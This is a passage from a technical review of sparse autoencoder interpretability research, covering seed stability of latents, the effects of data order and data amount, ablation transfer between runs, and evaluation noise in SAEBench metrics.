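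Gerasimov and colleagues used the known number of features to partly recover the crowded features from the SAE's reconstruction errors. They then added the recovered directions to the dictionary, froze them and retrained the encoder. Explained variance didn't improve, even though this case had a correct answer and the added directions brought the dictionary closer to it.

Their evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion but is weaker. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of vectors spreads. For samples of equal size, it was about 500 of the 768 dimensions (65%) for unstable latents and about 620 (81%) for stable ones. The unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions, but they are far less confined than vectors restricted to a plane in 32 dimensions.

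To compare seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues took the r main directions of the unstable latents in one run and measured how much of the unstable latents' decoder vectors in another run lay within their span. Across a range of r, the directions captured nearly as much of the other runs' vectors as of their own run's. A random subspace of r dimensions would capture r/768 on average, so at several hundred dimensions a large part of the overlap would arise by chance. Delisle and Tan report overlap alongside a chance level for a related group, the 455 GPT-2 latents most aligned with the dominant direction. The overlap between seeds averaged 0.68, where 1 means identical subspaces, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces of the same size. In Pythia-6.9B, where the group has only 114 latents, the overlap was 0.27 against a chance level of 0.03.

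A classifier gives clearer evidence that unstable latents occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a latent is unstable from its decoder vector alone. It worked almost as well on other seeds as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7. Calling every latent unstable would score around 0.2. They do not claim that shared subspaces account for all unstable latents.

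### When would two runs have to agree?

Two runs can disagree even if they learn identical dictionaries, because an input may have several equally good sparse codes. Suppose the dictionary has four directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The input (3, 3) is 3 times the first plus 3 times the second. It is also about 2.24 times the third plus 2.24 times the fourth. Both codes use two latents and have no error, but they share no active latents.

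In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use this kind of dictionary to prove an impossibility theorem. They construct a dictionary whose directions all lie in a subspace of only k dimensions, and show that for every continuous encoder there is another encoder with the same reconstructions and the same limit on active latents, but with different latents active on some inputs. The theorem covers only this specially constructed dictionary. The abstract also describes different latents as the likely result of separate training runs, but that claim rests on experiments because the theorem doesn't establish it.

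Their second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree, up to the order and sign of their latents:

- Both SAEs have a reconstruction error of at most ε on essentially every input.
- Latents that are active on either of two randomly drawn inputs point in nearly perpendicular directions. Formally, for any code z that uses only those latents, (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖², with a small δ.
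- The latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two of them always appear together.
- Within each combination, the activations vary independently enough to fill all k dimensions.

As ε approaches zero with the other quantities fixed, the differences between the two dictionaries and between their codes also approach zero. Nelson and colleagues corrected the last condition after discovering that their original version was too weak. They discovered this while formalising the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, with help from GPT-6 Astra.

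The second condition connects the theorem to the subspace explanation, because 20 latents in one plane can't be nearly perpendicular to each other. The first condition is harder to meet in practice. On artificial data, a variant with a more powerful encoder reduced the error to 0.001, and two runs then activated almost exactly the same latents. On Pythia-160M, an ordinary TopK SAE had an error of 0.166, and the variant reduced it only to 0.148. The variant's runs also agreed with each other slightly less than the TopK runs did. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Whatever the cause, a guarantee for errors close to zero implies little about errors this large.

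The same experiment shows that comparing decoder vectors can miss large differences in which latents are active. The TopK dictionaries had an average matched cosine of 0.81, close to the figure Song and colleagues found on the same language model. But on a given input, only 40% of the latents active in at least one run were active in both. With 40 active latents per run, the two runs shared about 23.

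### What do unstable latents do?

The instability of some latents would hardly matter if those latents did almost nothing. In their main GPT-2 experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents activate on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. To allow for this difference, they compared removing N randomly chosen stable latents with removing 4N randomly chosen unstable ones, repeating each draw ten times. At the average rates, the unstable group would fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group. Removing the unstable group still changed explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable group reduced it far more. Next-token prediction showed the same pattern.

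Even so, unstable latents apparently help reconstruction a little. When the researchers initialized an SAE with only recurring latents and trained it briefly, some latents drifted towards directions that recur less often.

Random draws can also miss a small number of influential latents. Delisle and Tan removed latents one at a time and ranked them by how much damage each removal caused. On average, 47 of GPT-2's top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Five of the ten language models they tested showed an equally strong pattern. In the two Gemma models, however, the top latents recurred more often than the rest.

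The two studies are compatible. Delisle and Tan also found that more important latents recur slightly more often across whole dictionaries, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. The exceptions are the latents that share the dominant direction. They make up about 1% of live latents, and a random sample of unstable latents would contain few of them.

These exceptions are also probably not important in the usual sense. In the tilted-pair example, removing both latents leaves a squared error of a². Removing only one leaves the same error, because the remaining latent's sideways part no longer cancels. At wider angles, removing one is worse than removing both. Something similar seems to happen in real models. In four of them, Delisle and Tan reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage by removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction.

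The method of removal matters too. On GPT-2, replacing a latent's activations with their average gave much the same result as setting them to zero, and only 4% of the top 50 had a match in another run. But when Delisle and Tan replaced only the non-zero activations, using others drawn from the same latent, 83% had a match. On Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% had a match with this last method.

Automatically generated explanations suggest that the more typical unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran". The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. From the explanations alone, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

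Stable latents also had better autointerp scores on average, and the share with perfect scores was 4.5 times as high as among unstable latents. This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that some latents without a counterpart in other runs are well explained. The keyword counts themselves include about 1,000 unstable latents whose explanations scored above 0.7.

A good explanation shows that a latent has a recognisable pattern, but other runs may divide up the same material differently. One run might have a latent for words starting with "Tor" where another has one for a wider group of similar beginnings. Nobody has shown that this happens with the spelling latents, but it would explain why they can be described accurately and still rarely reappear in other runs. High explanation scores aren't strong evidence of reproducible structure, since Gerasimov and colleagues also obtained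 them from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Does removing a match have the same effect?

Researchers who remove a latent to see what it does need its counterpart in another run to have a similar direction and to change the network's output in the same way when removed. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors.

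Li trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each and paired them one-to-one with latents in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the first latent and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output, then separately removed its match and recorded the change δ′. The pair passes if

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

with both sums taken over the test images. In other words, the difference between the two effects must be at most half the size of the first effect. In the table, a close match has a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder vectors.

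| Encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Close matches | Close matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

Every pair that passed was a close match, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. But close matches often failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2.

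A short calculation shows why 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. At the layer where the SAE operates, Li shows that the same error ratio for a pair is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best possible r is cρ, which gives an error of 1 − (cρ)². To get this down to 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would therefore fail at this layer even if they activated in perfect proportion. When Li fitted thresholds that best predicted the result at the output, the decoder cosine had to be at least 0.96. Counts of shared latents at 0.7 are counts of similar directions, and fewer of those pairs would be interchangeable in an experiment.

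Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE. Among pairs that weren't close matches, this passed at most 11 times in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048 attempts. Two runs may span the same subspace, but a fixed mixture of latents from one generally can't replace a single latent from the other, because their latents activate on different tokens. Li tested vision encoders with rather dense SAEs (up to 552 active latents per token), so the pass rates for language models could be quite different.

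Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, make a more optimistic argument from physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations. Their SAEs barely agreed across seeds, with an average matched cosine of 0.35, while chance would give a little under 0.3 for 512 latents in 128 dimensions. For each physical quantity, such as the height or slope of a wave, they removed the latent that tracked it best and measured the smallest share of the grid of positions and times that contained 80% of the effect. That share averaged 32%, compared with 59% for principal components.

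Patil and colleagues report that this localisation was stable even though the latents weren't, and conclude that it belongs to the network and not to a particular SAE. But they measured its stability across network seeds, using one SAE per network, whereas the low cosine comes from retraining the SAE on a fixed network. The spread they cite, under 0.05 for four of six equations, is also hard to reconcile with the standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33 in their main table, though those may be larger because they include differences between physical quantities. Different latents may well produce equally localised effects, but showing this would require repeating the removals with all three SAEs trained on each network.

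### Equal scores from different latents

The evidence is much firmer for reconstruction scores. In the five GPT-2 runs without an L1 penalty, Delisle and Tan changed only the initial weights. Outside the dominant direction, the SAEs left 13.94% of the variance unexplained, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.03 percentage points. Yet on average only 45.8% of one run's latents had a match in another. Someone looking only at reconstruction error would think the result had replicated almost perfectly.

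Sparse probing can be just as uninformative about stability. Delisle and Tan compared ordinary SAEs with ones trained after removing the dominant direction from the activations. Removing it greatly increased agreement on the most important latents in the affected models. They then trained probes on 20 latents from each SAE for four text classification tasks. In every language model they tested, average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two kinds of SAE. A ranking based on such scores could be perfectly repeatable even if findings about individual latents held in only one run.

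## Do data order and the amount of data matter as much as the initial weights?

Delisle and Tan changed only the initial weights between their GPT-2 runs and found low overlap. In other studies, changing the seed also changes the data order or even the texts, so their overlap figures reflect those changes too.

### What a new seed changes

Most of the studies in the table, including *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), changed only the initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) changed both the initial weights and the data order in six runs, and only the order in one further pair.

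| Study | Initial weights | Data order | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Differ | Same | Same |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Differ | Same | Same |
| Delisle and Tan | Differ | Same | Same |
| Lim and colleagues | Differ | Same | Same |
| Li, six runs | Differ | Differ | Same |
| Li, one pair | Same | Differ | Same |
| Braun and colleagues | Differ | Differ | Differ |

When the data order is fixed, overlap measures how many latents reappear when only the initial weights change. A researcher who trains an SAE with their own code will change the order too, and probably the texts, so they should expect less agreement than these studies report. The 96 GPT-2 runs used 96 sets of initial weights but only one data order. Lim and colleagues suspect that the shared order makes their own runs easier to match, though they didn't test this.

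The Gemma Scope SAEs have the opposite problem, because their shared initialization seed may itself account for some of the matches between them.

### One start, two orders

Li directly measures the effect of data order alone. The experiment uses TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and a k of 32, each trained on about 200 million activations from Pythia-70M. A latent counts as shared if its nearest decoder vector in the other run has an absolute cosine above 0.9. This threshold is much stricter than the usual 0.7, so the results aren't comparable with the 42% or 75% from earlier studies.

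At layer 3, the six runs with different initial weights and different data orders shared an average of 19.8% of their latents across all 15 pairs. The two runs with the same initial weights shared 30.0%. Overlap rises during training between runs with different initial weights, which start with almost nothing in common, and falls between the two runs that start out identical.

A mild change in data order was enough to leave 70% of latents without a close match. Every run received the same activations in the same broad sequence, and Li shuffled them only within blocks of a million, or about 244 training batches.

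The experiment shows that data order matters a lot and that shared initial weights still have a detectable effect after 200 million activations. It doesn't show which matters more, because it includes no runs with different initial weights and the same data order. For the same reason, the difference of ten percentage points between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the initial weights.

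There is also only one pair with a shared start, but another of Li's measurements suggests that this pair's higher overlap isn't a fluke. An attribution graph describes how latents at one layer affect those at the next, and Li tested how well one run's graph could reproduce another's after one-to-one matching. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reproduction, the averages for the six runs lay between 0.220 and 0.222, while the pair with the shared start reached 0.349. The gap was similar for encoder vectors at layer 4, where 12% had a near-copy in a run with a different start and 26% had one in the run with the same start.

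None of this showed up in reconstruction. The eight SAEs at layer 3 left between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance unexplained.

### Does longer training bring runs together?

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rises with training length. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether enough training would remove the disagreement, using their main GPT-2 set-up with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. It was already between 8% and 10% at one billion tokens, so training on ten times as many tokens lowered it by at most two percentage points.

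The share of stable latents kept rising with more training, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Since the unstable share hardly changed, the extra training must mostly have made fairly reliable latents very reliable.

Lim and colleagues tracked SAEs from three seeds at each of three values of k on a version of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, and the checkpoints were between 50 million and one billion tokens. The stable share reached 64% with a k of 64 and 56% with a k of 128, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again in both cases. With a k of 256, it stayed near zero and ended at 3.4%.

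These percentages are based on a looser definition of "stable" than the GPT-2 study's 95% cut-off. A latent counts as stable if it has a match in both of the other runs, so one that recurs in only half of runs has a one-in-four chance of qualifying.

The collapse at a k of 256 is too large for this to matter. About 69% of those latents were dead after a billion tokens, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues also tried a separate matching threshold for each k, based on how similar unrelated latents in the same dictionary are. This raised the share of matches at a k of 256 to at most 15%, compared with at least 66% at the two smaller values of k. One likely reason is that a code with 256 active latents in a 512-dimensional space is barely sparse, so many different dictionaries can reconstruct the input well.

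### Predicting stability from one run

Training several SAEs just to find out which latents recur is expensive. Lim and colleagues therefore tried to predict stability from six statistics of a single run:

- how often the latent is active
- its average activation when active
- how much reconstruction suffers without it
- the size of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias
- neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same dictionary

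At k = 64, a logistic regression on all six predictors reached an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Neighbour crowding was the best single predictor, with an AUC of 0.816, and latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Activation frequency alone reached 0.610. The task was somewhat easier than the one a user would face, because the researchers left out latents that recurred in only one of the two other runs.

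Agreement between runs was highest in the most crowded regions. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region should give each run more freedom to place its latents differently. Gerasimov and colleagues did see that pattern in artificial data, where the unstable features were the 20 that lay in a single plane. Lim and colleagues' matched latents activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. This is evidence against false matches, which a crowded region could produce because almost any direction there is close to some latent in the other run.

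Their preferred explanation is that crowded regions hold important concepts, and every run devotes many latents to them. Crowding may also partly measure how far a latent has moved from its random start. With 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the average cosine with the ten nearest neighbours would be only about 0.15, so a latent that has barely learned anything would look isolated. The results over time fit this idea. The six statistics predicted stability best at 50 million tokens (an AUC of 0.937), when only 15% of the labelled latents were stable. A classifier fitted at that point did much worse on the same SAEs at a billion tokens (an AUC of 0.697).

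The predictor works well on larger models from the same family. Fitted on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, close to the 0.831 of a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, but rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads raised the score to 0.772. All the labels come from runs with one data order, so a latent with high predicted stability would probably survive new initial weights but may not survive a reshuffle of the data.

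### How much data, and which data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B with 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations. They compared each smaller run with the 500-million run, counting a latent as shared if it met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion.

The table gives results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B with randomly selected activations. The scores are for 16,384 latents and a k of 80.

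| Activations | Loss recovered | Autointerp | Sparse probing | SCR | Latents shared with the 500M run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.732 | 0.352 | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.366 | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.729 | 0.356 | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.354 | – |

The SAE trained on 1% of the data came within 0.01 of the full run on three of the four scores, but shared almost none of its latents with the full run. The sparse probing score rose, fell and rose again, and with only one run per row, we can't tell whether the data or chance caused those changes.

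ReLU SAEs shared more latents than BatchTopK SAEs on every model. At 50 million activations, they shared 47% versus 29% on Gemma-2-2B, 30% versus 18% on Qwen3-8B, and 32% versus 15% on Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues, who averaged cosines over whole dictionaries, had found the reverse order on Pythia-160M.

Three things make the shared percentages harder to interpret than they look:

- There is no second 500-million run from a different seed. If two such runs shared only 40% of their latents, then 29% would already be most of what is achievable.
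- The smaller runs may differ in training length as well as data. Ghosh and colleagues write that every budget has the same number of optimization steps, and also that training uses each retained activation once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000, so both statements can't be right.
- The runs very probably started from the same weights. Two of the three matched pairs printed as examples have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). In independent runs with 16,384 latents, each such coincidence would have a chance of about 1 in 16,000.

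If the dictionaries started from the same weights, some of the matches between their latents may be left over from those weights. Ghosh and colleagues found that even at 5 million activations, 67% of the BatchTopK latents had the same partner whether the matching used encoder or decoder vectors. They conclude that recognisable counterparts emerge early and become more similar later. But one of the pairs with the same index has an average cosine below 0.2, which looks more like two copies of one initial vector that drifted apart.

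Repeating a small amount of data is no substitute for new data. Li also trained SAEs on just 12,288 different activations, going through them almost 2,700 times. Pairs of runs with 16,384 latents shared 0.004% of them, which is less than one latent per dictionary. Those SAEs had more latents than training activations, so each could have memorised the data in its own way. But with 2,048 latents, the overlap was still only 0.34%.

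Which activations are chosen matters, as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million activations on Gemma-2-2B, the vectors chosen by farthest-point sampling were 29% longer than average. The resulting SAEs recovered less of the language model's loss and did worse on SCR, but had higher autointerp scores in 79% of the matched comparisons.

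That advantage may come from sparsity rather than diversity. In the set-up from the table, at 5 million activations, random selection gave an L0 of 80 and farthest-point sampling gave 51. Sparser SAEs tend to score higher on autointerp anyway. Among the ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents and the full data, the score rose from 0.712 at an L0 of about 1,290 to 0.849 at an L0 of 84. A fair test would compare the two selection methods at the same L0.

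The choice of training text may also affect how well seeds agree. Cho and colleagues argue in *FaithfulSAE* (2025) that text from outside sources partly differs from what the language model learned to handle. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Cho's team found more agreement between seeds when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated. This finding compares runs that share a corpus, so it doesn't measure how many latents survive a switch from one corpus to another.

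### Why scores level off first

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the activations and one trained on all of them approach the same encoder and decoder vectors, apart from their order, as the total amount of data grows. The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. Both runs minimise the same loss on the same kind of data.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the loss over all possible data.
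3. Training comes close to the best solution for its sample.
4. All the best solutions contain the same latents.

Collecting more data directly helps only with the second assumption. The fourth fails whenever several dictionaries share the lowest possible loss, as in Delisle and Tan's example of data along a single line. Extra data then brings every run closer to that loss without favouring any one of these dictionaries. Reconstruction scores level off because there is little error left to remove, but the latents can still differ between runs however much data is added.

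Even where a single best dictionary exists, some latents affect the loss much less than others. In the main GPT-2 experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, only about three of the 64 latents active on a typical token were unstable. A run can learn different directions for all the unstable latents with very little loss in reconstruction quality, so training only weakly constrains those directions.

Sparse probing with k = 1 is even less sensitive to the rest of the dictionary. A run needs only one suitable latent per task to score well, and that latent can differ between runs.

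## How much does a score move when the same dictionary is scored again?

Ghosh and colleagues reported sparse probing scores that rose, fell and rose again as they added training data. Some of that movement could come from the scoring, because most SAEBench metrics use a random sample of texts or latents. To measure this reseed noise, Chanin scored finished dictionaries five times each.

### Five scores for one dictionary

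Chanin used four public SAEs. Two are Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 and 16,000 latents. The other two, for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, have about 32,000 latents each. Chanin ran six evaluations on each SAE with five evaluation seeds, except that RAVEL ran only on the Gemma SAEs because its ready-made datasets are specific to Gemma-2-2B. SAEBench normally stores and reuses some of the language model's activations, but Chanin turned this off to keep the five runs independent.

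The table gives results for the larger Gemma SAE. The minimum reliable difference is the smallest gap between two single scores that changing the seed alone would rarely produce.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.2% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.3% |
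| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.5% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 1.2% |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 2.8% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 4.4% |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 6.2% |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 23% |

The CVs differ by a factor of about a hundred, but low mean scores inflate some of them. RAVEL cause, SCR at N = 500 and TPP at N = 50 have almost the same standard deviation, and a gap of 0.05 between two dictionaries would be doubtful on all three.

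Chanin compared the five-seed averages for the smaller Gemma SAE with nine of the single scores that Karvonen and colleagues had already released for it. The largest difference was 0.042, for SCR at N = 500. Three of the differences are larger than the standard deviation, and the one for autointerp is more than twice the standard deviation, although Chanin describes all nine as well within it. Reseed noise could still explain all nine differences.

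### What the seed redraws

In sparse probing, each task uses 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and changing the seed can change which texts are chosen. Different training texts can change which latent has the largest difference in mean activation, and therefore which latent the classifier uses. SCR and TPP use the same sample sizes but have more steps that can vary, such as training extra probes in small batches and ranking the latents by their influence on a probe.

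RAVEL uses 7,000 examples to train a mask that selects which latent values to copy, and tests it on 3,000 others. On the larger Gemma SAE, its cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Their mean, the disentanglement score, has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the two scores must move in almost exactly opposite directions. Presumably some masks make stronger edits, which change the intended attribute more often but also disturb the others, and these effects nearly cancel in the mean.

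For autointerp, the seed determines which 1,000 latents are scored and which texts are used for each. The two language models can also answer differently each time. The spread of an average over 1,000 latents is about 32 times smaller than the spread of individual scores, so the average can be steady even if the scores of single latents are not.

Chanin also ran autointerp with the same 1,000 latents every time. On the larger Gemma SAE this halved the standard deviation to 0.002, but on the smaller one it stayed at 0.003. The averages rose by 0.007 and 0.009, perhaps because the fixed sample happened to include latents that were easier to describe. Fixing the sample may turn some of the noise into a constant error. That error wouldn't cancel out when comparing dictionaries, because latent 5 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to latent 5 in another.

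### Why 113 datasets give steadier scores than five

Chanin attributes the steadiness of sae-probes scores to the benchmark's 113 datasets (sparse probing has five) and its use of cross-validation to choose the penalty. More datasets help because errors in different tasks partly cancel when the scores are averaged. If the errors are independent, the noise in an average of T tasks is proportional to 1/√T.

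However, the five sparse probing datasets supply 35 yes/no tasks, so it is fairer to compare 113 with 35. The larger number of tasks alone would reduce the noise by a factor of √(113/35), or about 1.8. The difference was much bigger on the larger Gemma SAE at k = 1, where the standard deviation was 0.001 for sae-probes and 0.009 for sparse probing.

A rough estimate of the noise from sampling test texts helps to identify the source of the remaining variation. An accuracy p measured on n test texts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For sparse probing, with p = 0.722 and n = 1,000, this is 0.014 per task, or 0.0024 for an average of 35 independent tasks. The observed noise is nearly four times as large. Test sets in Kantamneni and colleagues' collection average 1,945 examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.0009 for the average of 113 tasks, close to the observed 0.001.

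So sae-probes is about as steady as its test sets allow, while sparse probing has a lot of additional noise. One likely source is that tasks from the same dataset share texts, so their errors don't cancel as well. Another is that the classifier uses a single latent. If two latents are nearly tied, new training texts can switch the classifier from one to the other and change the task's accuracy considerably. The noise on this SAE fell to 0.003 at k = 5, where one switch matters less.

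The advantage isn't universal, though. On the Llama SAE, sae-probes and sparse probing had the same standard deviation at k = 1 (0.003).

### Deriving the minimum reliable difference

Suppose two dictionaries have the same true score and a researcher evaluates each once. If the noise in each score is independent and has standard deviation σ, the difference between the scores has variance 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. If the noise is also normally distributed, the two scores would differ by less than 1.96 × σ√2, or about 2.77σ, 95% of the time.

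But σ is unknown. Chanin has only an estimate s from five scores, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.6s to 2.9s. Student's t-distribution allows for this uncertainty. With five scores there are 4 degrees of freedom, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.776:

minimum reliable difference = t(0.025, 4) × s × √2 = 2.776 × 1.414 × s ≈ 3.93s

We can try this test on the two Gemma SAEs. On autointerp, the larger one averaged 0.839 and the smaller one 0.820. If a researcher had scored each once and got these values, the gap of 0.019 would pass, because the threshold is 0.016 when s = 0.004. On sae-probes at k = 5, the scores are 0.800 and 0.806. This gap of 0.006 fails, because the threshold is 0.008 when s = 0.002.

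The largest change in Ghosh and colleagues' sparse probing scores was a drop of 0.058, from 0.787 to 0.729. That exceeds the sparse probing threshold for both Gemma SAEs at every k Chanin tested. If Ghosh and colleagues used evaluation settings similar to Chanin's, reseed noise is unlikely to explain the drop, which leaves the training data and chance differences between training runs.

Evaluating each dictionary S times and comparing the averages lowers the threshold to

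t(0.025, 2S − 2) × s × √(2/S)

The degrees of freedom are now 2S − 2 because both sets of scores contribute to the estimate of s. The threshold for a difference is 2.776 × 0.816 × s, or 2.27s, for S = 3 and 2.306 × 0.632 × s, or 1.46s, for S = 5. Chanin prints about 1.6s and 1.0s, which are the values the formula gives without the factor √2. With those values, two equally good dictionaries would appear to differ in about 12% of comparisons for S = 3 and 14% for S = 5, instead of the intended 5%.

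The sae-probes gap failed as a single comparison but passes with five evaluations per dictionary, because the threshold is then 1.46 × 0.002, or about 0.003. Two evaluations per dictionary would not have been enough. An estimate of s from so few scores is so uncertain that t(0.025, 2) is 4.30, which makes the threshold 4.30s.

The 5% error rate also applies to each comparison separately. Seven designs make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair per metric would pass the test by chance.

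### When the threshold is too strict or too lenient

The derivation assumes that the two dictionaries get independent samples. With its default seed, SAEBench uses the same probing texts for both dictionaries, so an unusually easy sample raises both scores. Part of the noise cancels in the difference, so the true threshold for probing is probably lower than 3.93s.

A bigger problem is that s depends on the dictionary. The next table shows the standard deviations for all four SAEs.

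| Metric | Gemma, 65,000 latents | Gemma, 16,000 latents | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

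The noise varies between the SAEs almost ninefold for SCR at N = 500 and about eightfold for TPP at N = 50, more than the maximum of about twofold that Chanin reports. The differences in most rows could be due to chance, which can make two standard deviations differ by a factor of three when each comes from only five scores. Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold when precision matters. On GPT-2, the threshold for SCR at N = 500 would be 0.24, more than the average score of 0.222.

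Reseeding also leaves some settings, such as batch size, unchanged. The software guide in SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* recommends using the same batch size for every SAE, because steps such as training a binary mask can otherwise give slightly different results. Scores from two labs that use different batch sizes to suit their hardware could therefore differ by more than the reseed noise.

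Repeating an evaluation takes little compute compared with training. According to SAE Bench, sae-probes takes about 5 minutes per SAE after 25 minutes of set-up on a consumer GPU, and RAVEL takes 45 minutes after 45 minutes of set-up. Chanin's whole reseed experiment used about 40 hours on a faster data-centre GPU and $30 of language model calls. Training one SAE on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on the same type of GPU.

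### How much of the scale is usable?

How much noise matters depends on the gap between the scores of a useless dictionary and a good one. Chanin estimated the low end with a random control, a version of the smaller Gemma SAE with random weights and a threshold that gives it almost the same L0 as the original (124.5 and 124.7). This test used three seeds, fewer datasets for sparse probing and SCR, and only 200 latents for autointerp, so its scores differ from the earlier ones. The minimum reliable differences in the table come from the five-seed experiment on the same SAE.

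| Metric | Trained | Random | Gap | Minimum reliable difference | Gap ÷ difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.406 | 0.012 | 34 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.096 | 0.012 | 8 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.114 | 0.016 | 7 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | 0.210 | 0.035 | 6 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.7 |

The random dictionary reaches a sparse probing accuracy of 0.744, where guessing would give 0.5 and the maximum is 1. It scores this high because some of its 16,000 random directions happen to correlate with almost any given concept, and the evaluator picks the best five. A gain of 0.01 is about 9% of the distance between the random and the trained dictionary, but it is still too small to trust when each dictionary has been evaluated only once.

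SCR has a CV several times that of sparse probing, but the last column shows that the two metrics separate the trained dictionary from the random one about equally well. For TPP at N = 10, the gap between the trained and random dictionaries is smaller than the minimum reliable difference, so scoring each dictionary once couldn't reliably identify the random one.

Sae-probes is missing from the table because its scores are hard to reconcile. The trained SAE scored 0.881 in this test and 0.806 in the five-seed experiment, and none of the reductions Chanin describes applies to sae-probes. The random control scored 0.745.

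The figure for RAVEL is too high. An edit that changed nothing would have a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, for a disentanglement score of about 0.5. The random control scores lower than this because SAEBench's version of RAVEL puts the dictionary's reconstruction into the language model without adding back the reconstruction error, so a very poor reconstruction damages all the attributes. Measured from 0.5, the trained SAE's lead is about 0.2, or roughly 16 times the minimum reliable difference.

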